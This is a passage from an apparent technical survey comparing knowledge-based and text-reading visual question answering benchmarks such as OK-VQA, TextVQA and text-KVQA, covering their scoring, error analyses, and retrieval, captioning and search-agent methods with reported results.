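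The most informative comparison is with Pythia and BAN, which Singh and colleagues trained on TextVQA without OCR tokens. Both models could choose from the list of 8,000 answers. BAN had also appeared in the first OK-VQA comparison, and this Pythia was a revised version of the model that won the 2018 VQA challenge. Pythia scored 13.04%, only about five points more than the question-only network.

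The limited answer list explains some of this failure, since it capped the score at 48.46%. But Pythia scored only about a quarter of that. For many questions, the right answer was on the list, but the model could not match it to the text in the picture and had to rely on how the scene looked. Singh and colleagues report, for example, that most existing VQA models were biased towards answering "stop" for red signs.

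### Two other reading benchmarks from 2019

Other groups had the same idea at about the same time. Biten and colleagues released ST-VQA ("scene text" VQA), with 31,791 questions on 23,038 images from six existing datasets. They used only images where software found at least two pieces of text, so that there would be more than one possible answer. They also banned yes/no questions and required the answer to be in the text. A second worker answered each question independently, and the team checked the questions where the two answers differed.

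These stricter rules allowed a different method of scoring, which gives partial credit for small spelling errors:

score = 1 − d if d < 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Here d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one, divided by the length of the longer answer. Biten and colleagues call the average score over all questions ANLS, for average normalized Levenshtein similarity. A model that answers "freestyie" instead of "freestyle" gets one character out of nine wrong and scores 0.89. Under TextVQA's rule it would score 0 unless an annotator had made the same error. The drawback of ANLS is that an answer can earn most of the credit despite an important error, such as one wrong character in a licence number, which makes it the number of a different car.

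*Multimodal grid features and cell pointers for Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2020) later reported how well people answered 1,000 ST-VQA questions with the full image, with all its text blurred, and with only a list of the words in it. The text mattered much more than the rest of the picture, and people were especially good at answering from the list. Someone asked about a price, for example, can often pick out the only item that looks like one. This would also work for the licence number in TextVQA, but probably not for a question about the word near the star on a plane's tail.

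*OCR-VQA* (Mishra, Shekhar and colleagues, 2019) is much larger and narrower, with just over a million questions about 207,572 book covers. The team used templates to ask about the title, author, genre, year and edition, took the answers from the books' catalogue data, and had people reword the templates for variety. This made it easy to produce many questions, but they cover only one kind of object and a few facts about it. The covers were still difficult to read. The best of the three OCR systems the team tried recognised only 53% of the words in titles and 52% of those in authors' names before any spelling correction.

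## How do the two kinds of question differ in what they demand?

To answer a knowledge-based question, a model has to use the picture to find a fact that isn't in it, while an OCR-dependent question requires the model to find one spot in the picture and read the text there. These tasks involve different steps, and models fail at them in different ways.

### An elephant and a plane

"What is this animal poached for?" is an OK-VQA question about a photograph of an elephant. Jain, Kothyari and colleagues (2021), in *Select, Substitute, Search*, break the task into three steps:

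1. Select the words in the question that stand for something in the picture, here "this animal".
2. Substitute the name of that thing, which gives "What is elephant poached for?"
3. Search for the answer, which is "tusk".

After the second step, the model can answer the new question without the picture. A model with enough knowledge stored in its parameters can recall the fact instead of searching for it, but it still has to recognise the elephant first.

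Another OK-VQA question asks which musical instrument people used to make with parts from these animals, which are elephants. As with the teddy bear, a search without the animal's name finds little. Marino and colleagues generated searches automatically by combining words from the question with labels from image classifiers. "Elephant parts" and "instrument elephant" are more promising searches than "animals parts", which uses only words from the question. The method depends on the classifiers having a label for the right thing. For a question about a hairstyle, they returned labels such as "racket" and "tennis ball", and one of the resulting searches was "hairstyle tennis".

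Jain and colleagues found 2,640 questions in OK-VQA that fit their three steps, just under a fifth of the dataset. Many others are looser, such as one that asks what a picture might do if the viewer wore the proper glasses (the answer is "pop out"). On the questions that fit, their system selected the right words 67.2% of the time, substituted the right object 55.1% of the time and scored 30.5% on the final answers. Some of the substitution errors occurred because standard object detectors missed the right object or had no label for it, which happened for 24.7% of the questions.

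The reading question comes from Singh and colleagues: "What does it say near the star on the tail of the plane?" The answer is "jet", and they list five things a model must learn to do to get there:

1. Realise from "What does it say" that the question is about text.
2. Find the parts of the image that contain text.
3. Convert the pixels there into characters.
4. Use "near the star" and "on the tail" to choose the right piece of text.
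5. Decide whether to copy that text, as with the answer "16" to another question, or to use it as a clue to an answer on the model's own list, as with "jet".

Here the model needs the picture almost to the end. Putting the name of an object into the question would achieve nothing, since "plane" is already there. Even a full list of the words in the image would leave the fourth step undone unless it also gave their positions. (A later section describes models that encode them.)

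A wrong answer can hint at which step failed. The wrong answers in this table are invented:

| Step | What a failure might produce |
|---|---|
| Elephant: recognise the animal | "horn", which is right for a rhinoceros |
| Elephant: put its name into the question | "fur", which is right for many poached animals |
| Elephant: recall or look up the fact | "trunk", which is wrong but at least part of an elephant |
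| Plane: see that the question wants text | "a flag", which is a thing and not a word |
| Plane: find the text | "nothing" |
| Plane: read it | "jef" |
| Plane: choose among the texts | the airline's name from the side of the plane |
| Plane: copy or infer | "je", a copied fragment, when the text should have led the model to "jet" |

Real errors are sometimes this easy to interpret. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph for which the correct answer is "moma" and the model BLIP-2 answered "ama". (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model, used here to mean a vision-language model.) The answer "ama" is hard to explain unless the model was processing the right word but could not make out all the letters.

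Other errors are ambiguous. *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (2023), an earlier paper by much the same team, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, includes the question "how many times shall we think?" The correct answer was "twice" and BLIP-2 answered "once", which could be a misreading or a guess. Knowledge errors are usually ambiguous in the same way. "Horn" is an ordinary English word, and it doesn't show whether the model mistook the elephant for a rhinoceros or had the wrong fact.

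The answer to a reading question is often printed in the image, which fixes its wording, but an answer that draws on outside knowledge can be worded in several ways. A model that answers "ivory" to a question about an elephant may lose credit if the annotators wrote "tusk".

### How much of the picture matters

For a knowledge question, a model often needs to identify only a large object in the image, such as an elephant. A reading question usually depends on a small region of the image, and TextVQA's questions often have to specify which one.

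*Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the size of the relevant object or text in TextVQA and in GQA, a dataset of questions about everyday objects and their relationships. The researchers scaled every image to 224 by 224 pixels, counted the pixels in the box around the relevant object or text, and sorted the questions in each dataset into five equal groups.

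| Group of questions | Pixels covered by the objects in GQA | Pixels covered by the text in TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 100 to 1,409 | 26 to 80 |
| Second fifth | 1,409 to 5,043 | 80 to 143 |
| Middle fifth | 5,045 to 11,967 | 143 to 296 |
| Fourth fifth | 11,971 to 24,571 | 296 to 697 |
| Largest fifth | 24,588 to 50,176 | 698 to 50,176 |

At this resolution, the answer to a typical TextVQA question covers about as much area as one of the image's 256 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, while the objects in a typical GQA question cover the area of 26 to 61 patches. In the fifth of TextVQA questions with the smallest answers, a whole word may be 5 pixels tall and 16 wide.

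GQA is only a stand-in for OK-VQA, since its questions don't require outside knowledge. It also slightly overstates the size of the objects, because each box covers every object the question involves. But the gap is so wide that these details hardly matter. When a model shrinks its input images, TextVQA loses much more detail than A-OKVQA. TextVQA's validation photographs average 954 by 818 pixels, according to Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper, while A-OKVQA's average 581 by 480.

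Both kinds of question have exceptions. The OK-VQA question "Where are the two outer fruits primarily grown?" requires a model to pick out objects by position, and a question about a distant bird may depend on very few pixels. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that size also affected object questions, with GPT-4V's accuracy varying by 7.3 points across the five size groups in GQA, compared with 9.1 points in TextVQA. Some reading questions are easy, such as one about a crayon box that fills the frame.

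### Does small text cause the errors?

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper tested whether the size of the answer affects accuracy on TextVQA. They marked by hand every region in the validation images where the answer to a question appeared, and kept the 4,370 questions that had only one such region. They then divided the questions by the share of the image that the answer's box covered:

- small, below 0.005 (half a percent of the image): 773 questions
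- medium, from 0.005 up to 0.05: 2,411 questions
- large, 0.05 or more: 1,186 questions

Five models each answered the questions twice, first with only the photograph and then with a crop as well. The crop was the smallest square containing the answer's box, resized to the model's input resolution. Each cell in this table shows the accuracy without the crop, followed by the accuracy with it.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
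|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1% → 55.8% | 19.6% → 52.0% | 36.3% → 45.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8% → 69.6% | 30.6% → 61.6% | 45.3% → 53.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% → 70.0% | 47.7% → 65.4% | 50.7% → 57.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4% → 70.4% | 65.1% → 75.5% | 68.6% → 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% → 75.6% | 72.8% → 81.3% | 69.2% → 71.7% |

Without the crop, every model did worst on the small answers. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which were not trained on TextVQA, scored about 24 points lower on small answers than on large ones. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL were trained on the benchmark's training questions and still scored 11 and 12 points lower. GPT-4o did best on medium answers and scored seven points lower on small ones.

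These differences alone don't prove that size is the cause, because photographs with small text may be harder in other ways. Zhang, Hu and colleagues counted about 15 other pieces of text per image in the fifth of TextVQA with the smallest answer text, and about 8 in the fifth with the largest. The crop is a better test because the question and the model stay the same. It helped every model in every group, most of all where the text was smallest. InstructBLIP gained 48 points on small answers and 8 on large ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small size causes the errors.

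The conclusion is probably right, but cropping points to the answer as well as enlarging it, so a model no longer has to choose among the texts in the image. This seems to matter in the table. If cropping had only removed the disadvantage of being small, the three groups would probably have scored about the same. Instead, four of the five models did better on small answers than on large ones after cropping, by 16 points for InstructBLIP. The questions with small answers may have been easier in other ways, but a tight crop around a single word also leaves little else to choose from.

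Zhang and colleagues approached this problem by measuring attention, the weight that a model gives each part of the image while it computes an answer. They divided the attention for the actual question by the attention for a general request to describe the image, which removes patches that get a high weight whatever the question. They then compared the total inside the answer's box with the average for all boxes of the same size elsewhere in the image:

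attention ratio = relative attention inside the answer's box / average relative attention inside boxes of that size

A ratio of 1 means the model gave the answer's location no special weight. In the four open models, the ratio was well above 1 in most layers and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when the models answered wrongly, they had located the right place but failed to recognize what was there.

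This is weaker evidence than it seems. Most boxes of a given size contain wall, sky or pavement, so a model that gave extra weight to all the text in the image would also get a ratio above 1. Such a model could attend equally to the maker's name and the speaker style and still pick the wrong one.

A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers cropped each image around the region the model already attended to, which gave no outside hint about the answer. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the full validation set rose from 47.8% to 55.2%, and to 56.1% with a variant that also used gradients (a measure of how strongly each attention weight affects the answer). InstructBLIP's rose from 33.5% to 45.4% and 45.7%. The hand-placed crops had raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by about 17 points, averaged over the three size groups, so the attention-based crops achieved roughly half that gain. The other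 half could come from the hint or from the tighter fit of the hand-placed crops.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues more cleanly separated the effect of text size from the effect of having to choose the right text. They first asked models to read a single number on a plain white background, enlarging the digits while keeping their sharpness constant. Four of the five models read the larger digits better, though LLaVA-1.5 improved only slightly. The exception was Qwen-VL-Chat, whose developers had trained it on a large amount of text in images. When the researchers added as many as nine other numbers and asked for the one labelled "a", every model got worse. Even Qwen-VL-Chat, which made no mistakes with 12-point digits, lost ten percentage points with 8-point digits. So size and competing text can each cause errors, and training reduces the effect of both.

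The attention-based crops helped much more on TextVQA than on A-OKVQA, OK-VQA's successor. They raised LLaVA-1.5's score by seven or eight points on TextVQA but by less than two on A-OKVQA. For InstructBLIP, the gains were about 12 points and less than two. A closer view of the washing machine or the cart of doughnuts adds little if the model has already recognised it, and cropping can do harm when a question depends on the whole scene. In the 2023 paper, cropping helped BLIP-2 with VQA v2 questions about text and attributes but made counting and locating objects harder.

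The share of answers that count as small depends on how the boxes around them are drawn. The 2023 paper automatically matched each answer to the most similar word found by an OCR system, and put 56% of TextVQA's validation questions in the small group. With the hand-drawn boxes in the 2025 paper, the share is only 18%. The later figure is a better guide because the automatic boxes fit a single word, and sometimes the wrong one. Even with the hand-drawn boxes, 73% of answers cover less than a twentieth of the image.

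All five models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of their gaps are not a reliable guide to current models. The gap between small and large answers had already narrowed from 24 points for BLIP-2 to 3 for GPT-4o. Cropping raised the TextVQA score of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5 that accepts larger images, from 65.2% to 68.7%, about half the gain it gave LLaVA-1.5.

### How many answers fit on a list?

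The two benchmarks also differ in how predictable their answers are. The 2,000 most common answers cover 88.5% of OK-VQA's test set, while always choosing the best answer from a list of 8,000 would score only 48.46% on TextVQA.

The two figures are measured slightly differently. The first appears to count a question as covered if the list contains an answer that someone gave, while the second is a VQA accuracy, which includes partial credit. TextVQA's list must therefore contain an acceptable answer for somewhat more than 48% of its questions, but this difference would close only a small part of the 40-point gap.

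Jain and colleagues give a much lower figure for OK-VQA, finding only 48.9% of the test answers in the training set. They may have counted only one answer per question, or counted each different answer once, which would give rare answers more weight. Because five annotators answered each question, a list of answers is more likely to include at least one of theirs. The 88.5% is therefore best read as the share of questions on which a model that picks from such a list could earn some credit.

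OK-VQA's answers are mostly ordinary words. The most common are "ski", "bake", "surf", "skateboard" and "cook". The dataset limits how often an answer can recur, but the remaining answers are still words that any language model has learned. The hard part is linking a word such as "ivory" to the right picture.

TextVQA's roughly 45,000 questions have 26,263 different top answers. No answer list of practical length would contain "cu58 ckk", so a model has to build such an answer from the text it reads. Singh and colleagues report that 8.9% of the questions can only be answered by combining several OCR tokens.

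This difference affects how likely a model is to guess the right answer. A model that doesn't know why people poach elephants may still pick "ivory" from the words it associates with animals, but it has practically no chance of guessing the number on a licence plate it can't read.

### Questions that need both

Some questions require a model to read something and then know something about it. OK-VQA's question about when a soft drink company began, with the answer 1898, is one example. The model must identify the company, either by reading its name or by recognising the logo as a shape, and then supply the year. Another OK-VQA question shows street signs and asks "Which of these streets is famous for theater?" Jain and colleagues use it as an example of a question that needs text from the image and no other information. But reading all the signs correctly would not reveal which street has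 the theatres. The answer, "Broadway", also requires outside knowledge. (A later section considers how many OK-VQA questions depend on text.)

In 2019, the year OK-VQA and TextVQA appeared, another group built text-KVQA, a dataset specifically for questions that require both reading text and outside knowledge (Singh, Mishra and colleagues, *From Strings to Things*). One photograph shows a shop front with the word "Subway", and its questions include "Which restaurant is this?", "Can I get a sandwich here?" and "Is this a French brand?" All three require reading the sign, but the second and third also require facts about the company.

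A poster by Singh, Mishra and colleagues uses three other questions to contrast the same demands. "How many cars are there in this image?" requires only looking at the image, while "Which restaurant brand is written on the red wall?" requires reading. To answer "Can I get chicken dish here?", the model must read "KFC" and know what the restaurant sells.

To collect the shop fronts, the team searched the web for about 50 images of each of 1,000 brands, adding words such as "store" and "showroom" to the brand name. Workers removed images that did not show the name, leaving 500 brands and just over 10,000 images. The researchers added film posters and book covers from existing collections, bringing the total to 257,000 images, of which only about 4% are shop fronts. They gathered facts about the brands, films and books from sources such as Wikidata and the film database IMDb, in the form "KFC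 – started in – 1930". From these facts they generated 1.3 million question-answer pairs, and had people reword the questions for variety.

The most useful feature of text-KVQA is that no brand, film or book appears in both the training and test sets, so a model can't rely on having learned in training that a certain green and yellow sign belongs to a sandwich shop. It has to read an unfamiliar name and find the facts that go with it. The large number of yes/no questions is a weakness, since a model that can't read a shop's sign still has a fair chance of guessing whether the shop is French.

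A model can fail a mixed question by misreading the text or by lacking the relevant fact. If it reads the sign correctly 80% of the time and retrieves the right fact 80% of the time, and the two are independent, it will get both right 64% of the time. The two abilities can also help each other. Singh, Mishra and colleagues' system compared each word it read with the names in its knowledge base and considered those with similar spellings, so it could still match "Subway" after misreading a letter.

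Knowledge can also mislead a model. One text-KVQA photograph shows a business called HP, and the question is whether a driver can fill up with petrol there. The answer is yes, because this HP is a petroleum company. A model could read the name correctly but recall the computer maker and answer no. To avoid this, it has to use the rest of the scene to work out which company the name refers to.

### A practical test for sorting questions

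"What is this?" may require recognition, reading or knowledge, depending on the picture, so a question's wording does not always show what it requires. A more reliable test is to change the model's input and see whether its answer changes. Three useful changes are hiding the text in the image, supplying a transcript of that text, and supplying the name of the main object.

| Question | Hide the text | Supply a transcript | Supply the object's name |
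|---|---|---|---|
| What is this animal poached for? | No effect | No effect | Helps if the model did not recognise the elephant |
| What does it say near the star on the tail of the plane? | Removes the answer | Helps if the model could not read "jet" | No effect |
| Can I get a sandwich here? | Leaves the model to guess from the scene | Helps if the model could not read "Subway" but knows what it sells | The same, because the name is the text |

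Hiding the text mainly tests whether the question depends on reading, which it does if a capable model or a person can no longer answer. The other two changes test a particular model on that question, because they help only if missing information kept the model from answering correctly. A model that can already read the tail of the plane will give the same answer with or without a transcript, but the question is still OCR-dependent.

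When Zhang and colleagues added the output of an OCR system to LLaVA-1.5's prompt, the model's TextVQA score rose from 47.8% to 59.8%, so at least 12 points' worth of its errors were failures to read. The remaining errors are harder to attribute, because the OCR system also makes mistakes and a plain list of words doesn't indicate which one answers the question. Adding an attention-based crop as well raised the score to 64.0%.

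For knowledge questions, Jain and colleagues replaced phrases such as "this animal" with the correct name by hand. One version of their system, which searched the web and extracted answers from the results, rose from 18.1% to 33.6%. This is a large gain, especially since the system could only give answers from the training set, which contained just 42.1% of the test answers. With names it chose itself, the system scored 28.6%. Knowing that an animal is an elephant is of little use to a model that can't find out or recall why people poach elephants. BLOCK, a VQA model that did no searching, rose only from 24.1% to 25.7% with the correct names.

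The transcript test also works in reverse. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) turns text questions into images and compares a model's answers to the two versions. Its preliminary experiments used Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, and included questions from MMLU, a text-only exam covering many subjects. Both versions contain the same words and require the same knowledge, so a lower score on the image version suggests a problem with processing text as an image.

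Language priors can distort the results of all these tests. A model could still answer "Broadway" to the question about theatres when every street sign is blurred, because it is the obvious guess. The question would then seem to need no reading. Replacing the signs with another city's, so that the correct answer changes, would show whether the model had read them.

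## How do models supply knowledge that the image lacks?

A model that recognises an elephant in an image still needs outside knowledge to answer a question about why people poach elephants. It can look the fact up or recall it from its weights, and many systems do both. The OK-VQA scores that made these methods known date from 2019 to 2023 and are out of date, but they show what each method adds and where it fails.

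### Searching Wikipedia: ArticleNet

Marino and colleagues built a simple search system, ArticleNet, to see whether Wikipedia would help with their own benchmark. It works in four steps:

1. Combine words from the question with labels from image and scene classifiers to make search queries.
2. Send each query to Wikipedia's search function and keep the top article.
3. Keep the sentences in each article that use the query words most often.
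4. Score every word in those sentences with a trained network, and answer with the best one. A word's score is the network's estimate that the word is the answer, multiplied by its estimate that the sentence contains the answer.

ArticleNet alone scored 5.28%, well below the 14.93% of the network that received only the question. ArticleNet could only answer with a word from the articles it retrieved, and a poor query often retrieved the wrong ones.

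ArticleNet was more useful when combined with another model. When Marino and colleagues fed its representations of the best sentences into MUTAN, the score rose from 26.41% to 27.84%. BAN gained less, going from 25.17% to 25.61%. In one example, MUTAN alone answered that humans have 3 chromosomes, but with ArticleNet, which had found an article mentioning 23 pairs, it answered 23.

Marino and colleagues noticed that ArticleNet helped most with brands, science and cooking, and suggested that Wikipedia covers these subjects better. The evidence for this is thin, because although MUTAN gained five points on brands and four on science with ArticleNet, those categories are so small that the gains amount to about eight and four questions. The two-point gain on cooking is more reliable because it is measured on several hundred questions.

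OK-VQA also reports what MUTAN would score if ArticleNet's answer replaced its own whenever the correct answers showed that ArticleNet's was better. The score was 28.47%, only two points above MUTAN alone, because ArticleNet rarely found an answer that MUTAN had missed. A better search system might have found more.

### Retrievers that learn what to fetch

A search that counts matching words misses passages that express the same thing differently. Dense passage retrieval, a method from 2020, compares vectors instead. One network turns the query into a vector, another does the same for each passage, and the system fetches the passages with the highest scores:

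r(x, z) = F(x) · G(z)

Here x is the query, z is a passage, F and G are the two networks, and the dot stands for the inner product, which is large when the vectors point the same way. The system computes the passage vectors in advance, so it can search millions of them quickly.

The search query has to be text, so the system must first describe the picture in words. *A Thousand Words Are Worth More Than a Picture* (Gao, Ping and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called TRiG that represents each picture by a caption, labels for its objects and their attributes, and any text that OCR finds. TRiG uses the question and caption to fetch 100 of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The language model T5 then processes each passage together with the question and the description, and combines the results into one answer. TRiG scored 49.35%, or 50.50% with the pooled answers of six versions.

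Fetching more passages helps up to a point. The top five passages contained one of the annotators' answers for 45.8% of test questions, and the top 100 did for 86.6%. But a passage can contain the word "Africa" without being about where elephants live. Going from 25 passages to 100 raised the score by less than two points.

Retrievers are hard to train on OK-VQA because the dataset doesn't record which fact supports an answer. Researchers usually treat any passage that contains the answer as correct. *Entity-Focused Dense Passage Retrieval for Outside-Knowledge Visual Question Answering* (2022) points out that this training signal is especially weak for visual questions, because a useful passage must also fit the picture.

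Lin and Byrne (2022), in *Retrieval Augmented Visual Question Answering with Outside Knowledge*, tried to improve the signal by training the retriever and the answering model together. Their system, RA-VQA, fetches five documents for each training question and writes an answer from each. If a document contains an accepted answer and led the model to the right one, training raises its retrieval score. If it contains no accepted answer and led to a wrong one, training lowers its score. At test time the system picks the answer with the highest value of

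p(document | query) × p(answer | query, document)

so a confident answer from a doubtful document can lose to a less confident one from a better match.

| Version of RA-VQA | OK-VQA score |
|---|---|
| Question only | 28.05% |
| Question and a text description of the picture | 46.16% |
| The same, with five documents from a retriever that stays fixed | 51.22% |
| The same, with the retriever and answering model trained together | 53.81% |
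| The same, with 50 documents at test time | 54.48% |

Describing the picture added 18 points, documents five, joint training between two and three, and the extra documents less than one. Lin and Byrne correctly conclude that OK-VQA questions need outside knowledge, but T5 already contained much of it. The best version matched at least one annotator's answer on 59.4% of questions, and the version without documents also did so on about seven in ten of these. Some questions needed little outside knowledge, such as whether a broken television lying in a field is working.

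The document collection was also favourable. Its 168,306 documents came from Google searches and were chosen to cover the training and test questions. The top five retrieved documents contained an accepted answer for 82.8% of questions. When Lin and Byrne ran their own copy of TRiG with five documents from this collection, it scored 48.32%, compared with 45.51% for the original with five Wikipedia passages. RA-VQA still beat that copy by more than five points, so its training method made a difference too.

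### Describing the picture to a language model

If T5 knows so much already, a larger language model might not need documents at all. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*, tested this with a method called PICa. GPT-3 could process only text, so they gave it a description in place of the picture:

1. A captioning model writes a sentence about the picture, and a tagging service lists what is in it.
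2. The system finds 16 training examples with similar pictures and questions.
3. It builds a prompt from a short instruction, the 16 examples with their captions and answers, and the new caption and question.
4. GPT-3 continues the text with an answer.

PICa repeats this with five different sets of examples and keeps the answer that GPT-3 gives the highest probability. It scored 48.0% on OK-VQA, compared with 39.4% for the best earlier system, which was trained on all of OK-VQA's training questions.

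In one example, the caption mentions people with umbrellas in a snowy parking lot, and the question is how warm it can be in this weather. GPT-3 answered "32 degrees". It didn't need the image, because the caption named the weather and the rest was general knowledge. The caption serves the same purpose as the "substitute" step that Jain and colleagues describe, which replaces "this animal" with "elephant".

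Salaberria, Azkune and colleagues (2021), in *Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models*, compared captions with image features more directly. They trained two versions of BERT, a small language model, on OK-VQA. The version that received captions scored 32.5%, and the one that received image features scored 29.6%. In one case the caption named an elephant, and only the caption version could say that the animal comes from Africa. The advantage disappeared when both versions first trained on VQA v2, after which they scored 36.0% and 35.7%. Image features seem to need more training examples than OK-VQA provides, while a caption is already in a form that the language model can use. With a much larger language model, T5-11B, captions alone reached 47.9%. (A later section returns to the effect of size.)

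Some of PICa's score had little to do with the picture. GPT-3 scored 30.1% without any description of it, more than MUTAN had achieved with both the picture and Wikipedia. In a simpler version of PICa that chose its solved examples at random, adding one example raised the score from 16.4% to 34.0%. One random example can't have given GPT-3 many facts, so it probably showed what kind of short answer the benchmark requires.

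### What a caption leaves out

Captions are generated without the question, so they can omit details needed to answer it. Salaberria and colleagues give the example of a dish whose caption mentions meat but not how it was cooked. The image version of BERT could detect that the meat was grilled, while the caption version had to answer without that information. On VQA v2, where such details matter more, captions scored 59.6% and image features 65.8%. PICa scored 56.1% on the same benchmark, against 73.8% for a trained model that used the image. PICa answered "black" for a snowboarder's red jacket and miscounted the giraffes in a picture.

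Better descriptions recover some of the loss. PICa's score on OK-VQA rose from 46.9% with one automatic caption to 53.3% with five human ones. Gao and colleagues gained almost six points by replacing their object labels with more detailed ones. They also reviewed 50 of TRiG's wrong answers, some of which had more than one cause. Half involved information lost in turning the picture into text, and 24% involved a failure to fetch relevant passages.

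Adding text from the image helped only slightly on OK-VQA. When Lin and Byrne added OCR output to the captions and labels, without any documents, the score rose from 45.31% to 46.16%. In a similar test by Gao and colleagues, it rose from 42.94% to 43.53%. On TextVQA, OCR output raised LLaVA-1.5's score by 12 points. The small gains on OK-VQA suggest that few of its questions depend on reading, although OCR errors could hide some of the benefit.

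Later systems were designed to fit the description to the question. *GeReA* (2024) generates captions for each question, so a question about cooking can lead to a caption that describes how the meat was cooked.

### Adding candidate answers: Prophet

*Prophet* (Yu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem differently, by adding suggestions from a model that has processed the image itself, because a caption can omit what the question is about. In one example, the question is what fruit comes from the trees in a picture, but the caption mentions only people walking in a city square.

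This first model is an ordinary VQA model, trained on general VQA data and then on OK-VQA, without any outside source. It produces ten candidate answers with a confidence score for each. For a picture of a parked motorcycle and the question "What sport can you use this for?", the list begins with "race" (0.53), "motorcycle" (0.41) and "motocross" (0.19). The model's internal vectors also help find training questions likely to have similar answers, which serve as solved examples. GPT-3 then receives the caption, the question, the candidates and these examples, and it may choose a candidate or give its own answer.

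Prophet scored 61.1% with a VQA model called MCAN and 62.5% with a stronger one, mPLUG. Tests with slightly fewer examples show what each part of the prompt contributed:

| Prompt | OK-VQA score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 60.84% |
| Without the caption | 58.27% |
| Without the confidence scores | 55.46% |
| Without the candidates | 49.63% |

The candidates raised accuracy by 11 points and the caption by less than three. MCAN alone scored 53.04%, and GPT-3 improved on that by about eight points. GPT-3 kept MCAN's first choice on 68% of questions. On another 10%, it gave an answer that was not among the candidates, and it scored 42% on those questions, compared with 12% for MCAN.

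Better image recognition also improved Prophet's results on OK-VQA. Marino and colleagues had found that stronger versions of ResNet improved MUTAN only slightly. But when Yu and colleagues replaced an older set of image features in MCAN with features from CLIP, MCAN's score rose from 46.83% to 53.04%. The final score of Prophet, which also had a good source of facts, rose from 55.34% to 60.84%. CLIP had learned from a huge number of pictures with accompanying text, so it could connect pictures with many more names and ideas than a network trained on a fixed set of labels.

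Three annotators examined 172 of the Prophet answers that had been marked wrong and found that the most common cause was still incorrect knowledge or reasoning, followed by a poor understanding of the picture. A considerable share of the answers were correct but worded differently from the reference answers.

### Answering from a vision-language model's weights

A large vision-language model can answer the question without a caption or a search. It processes the image itself, so it can use details that a caption would omit, such as grill marks on meat. It can also use facts it learned from text and captioned pictures during training.

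Yu and colleagues include two such models from 2022 in their comparison of methods. Flamingo, with 80 billion parameters, scored 57.8% on OK-VQA when its prompt contained 32 solved examples. PaLI, with 17 billion parameters, scored 64.5%, two points above the best version of Prophet.

According to Yu and colleagues, Flamingo took 15 days to train on 1,536 of Google's specialised chips, and PaLI took 7 days on 1,024. Prophet's MCAN took four days to train on a single graphics card, but each question then cost about 20 cents in GPT-3 fees, or roughly $1,000 for the whole test set.

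| Year | System | Main source of knowledge | OK-VQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MUTAN | OK-VQA's training questions | 26.41% |
| 2019 | MUTAN with ArticleNet | Wikipedia | 27.84% |
| 2021 | PICa | GPT-3 | 48.0% |
| 2022 | TRiG | Wikipedia and T5 | 49.35% |
| 2022 | RA-VQA | Web documents and T5 | 54.48% |
| 2022 | Flamingo | Its own weights | 57.8% |
| 2022 | PaLI | Its own weights | 64.5% |
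| 2023 | Prophet with mPLUG | GPT-3 and a trained VQA model | 62.5% |

The large jump between 2019 and 2021 came with large language models, and every later system in the table includes one. The table doesn't prove that stored knowledge is better than lookup, because the systems also differ in size, training and image processing. For a closer comparison, Yu and colleagues used the VQA model from MAVEx, an earlier retrieval system, to supply Prophet's candidate answers. On its own, this model scored about 35%. MAVEx raised that to 40.28% by checking candidates against Wikipedia, ConceptNet and Google Images, while GPT-3 raised it to 44.97%. GPT-3's larger gain may come partly from better reasoning about the evidence, and not only from more stored knowledge.

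All of these scores are too old to indicate what current models can do. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Ground Then Rank*, observe that the general knowledge in OK-VQA increasingly falls within what large models learn in training. They test lookup on two harder benchmarks from 2023, InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA, whose questions concern specific things with their own Wikipedia pages. (A later section describes these benchmarks.)

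### Agents that decide when to search

One of Ma and colleagues' examples shows a walleye and asks what the fish eats. A model that recognises the species may know the answer or need only a text search, but a model that doesn't must first identify the fish. The systems described so far follow the same fixed steps for every question, whereas a search agent chooses its next step based on what it has found.

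Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Search*, built an agent called DBAgent from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small vision-language model. At each step it writes out some reasoning and then takes one of four actions:

- **Image search:** find the most similar picture in a Wikipedia collection and return the article it belongs to.
- **Text search:** write a query and get back three passages.
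- **Caption:** describe the picture in words, to help with a later query.
- **Answer:** stop searching and give the final answer.

The agent adds each result to what it already has and chooses its next action, until it answers or reaches a step limit. For the fish, it could use an image search to find the name "walleye" and then a text search to find out what walleye eat.

The researchers used worked examples to train the model to make these choices. They first checked whether the model could answer each training question unaided. If it could, the example showed it answering immediately. If it recognised the subject but lacked the fact, the example used text search. If it couldn't identify the subject, the example used image search and a caption. The researchers trained the model only on its decisions, not on the text that the searches returned, so that it would learn how to search instead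 of memorising articles.

| System, all using Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 20.3% | 23.7% |
| An image search for every question | 22.5% | 27.7% |
| A caption and text search for every question | 24.7% | 30.5% |
| DBAgent before training | 23.9% | 24.4% |
| ReflectiVA, a trained system with fixed steps | 36.8% | 43.9% |
| DBAgent after training on both benchmarks | 45.2% | 48.7% |

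Chen and colleagues attribute the agent's advantage to deciding when and how to search. The comparison with ReflectiVA is the fairest test of this because both systems were trained, and the agent scored about eight points higher on one benchmark and five on the other. Training probably accounts for much of DBAgent's far larger lead over the simple searches, since the untrained agent often answered without searching and did little better than the plain model.

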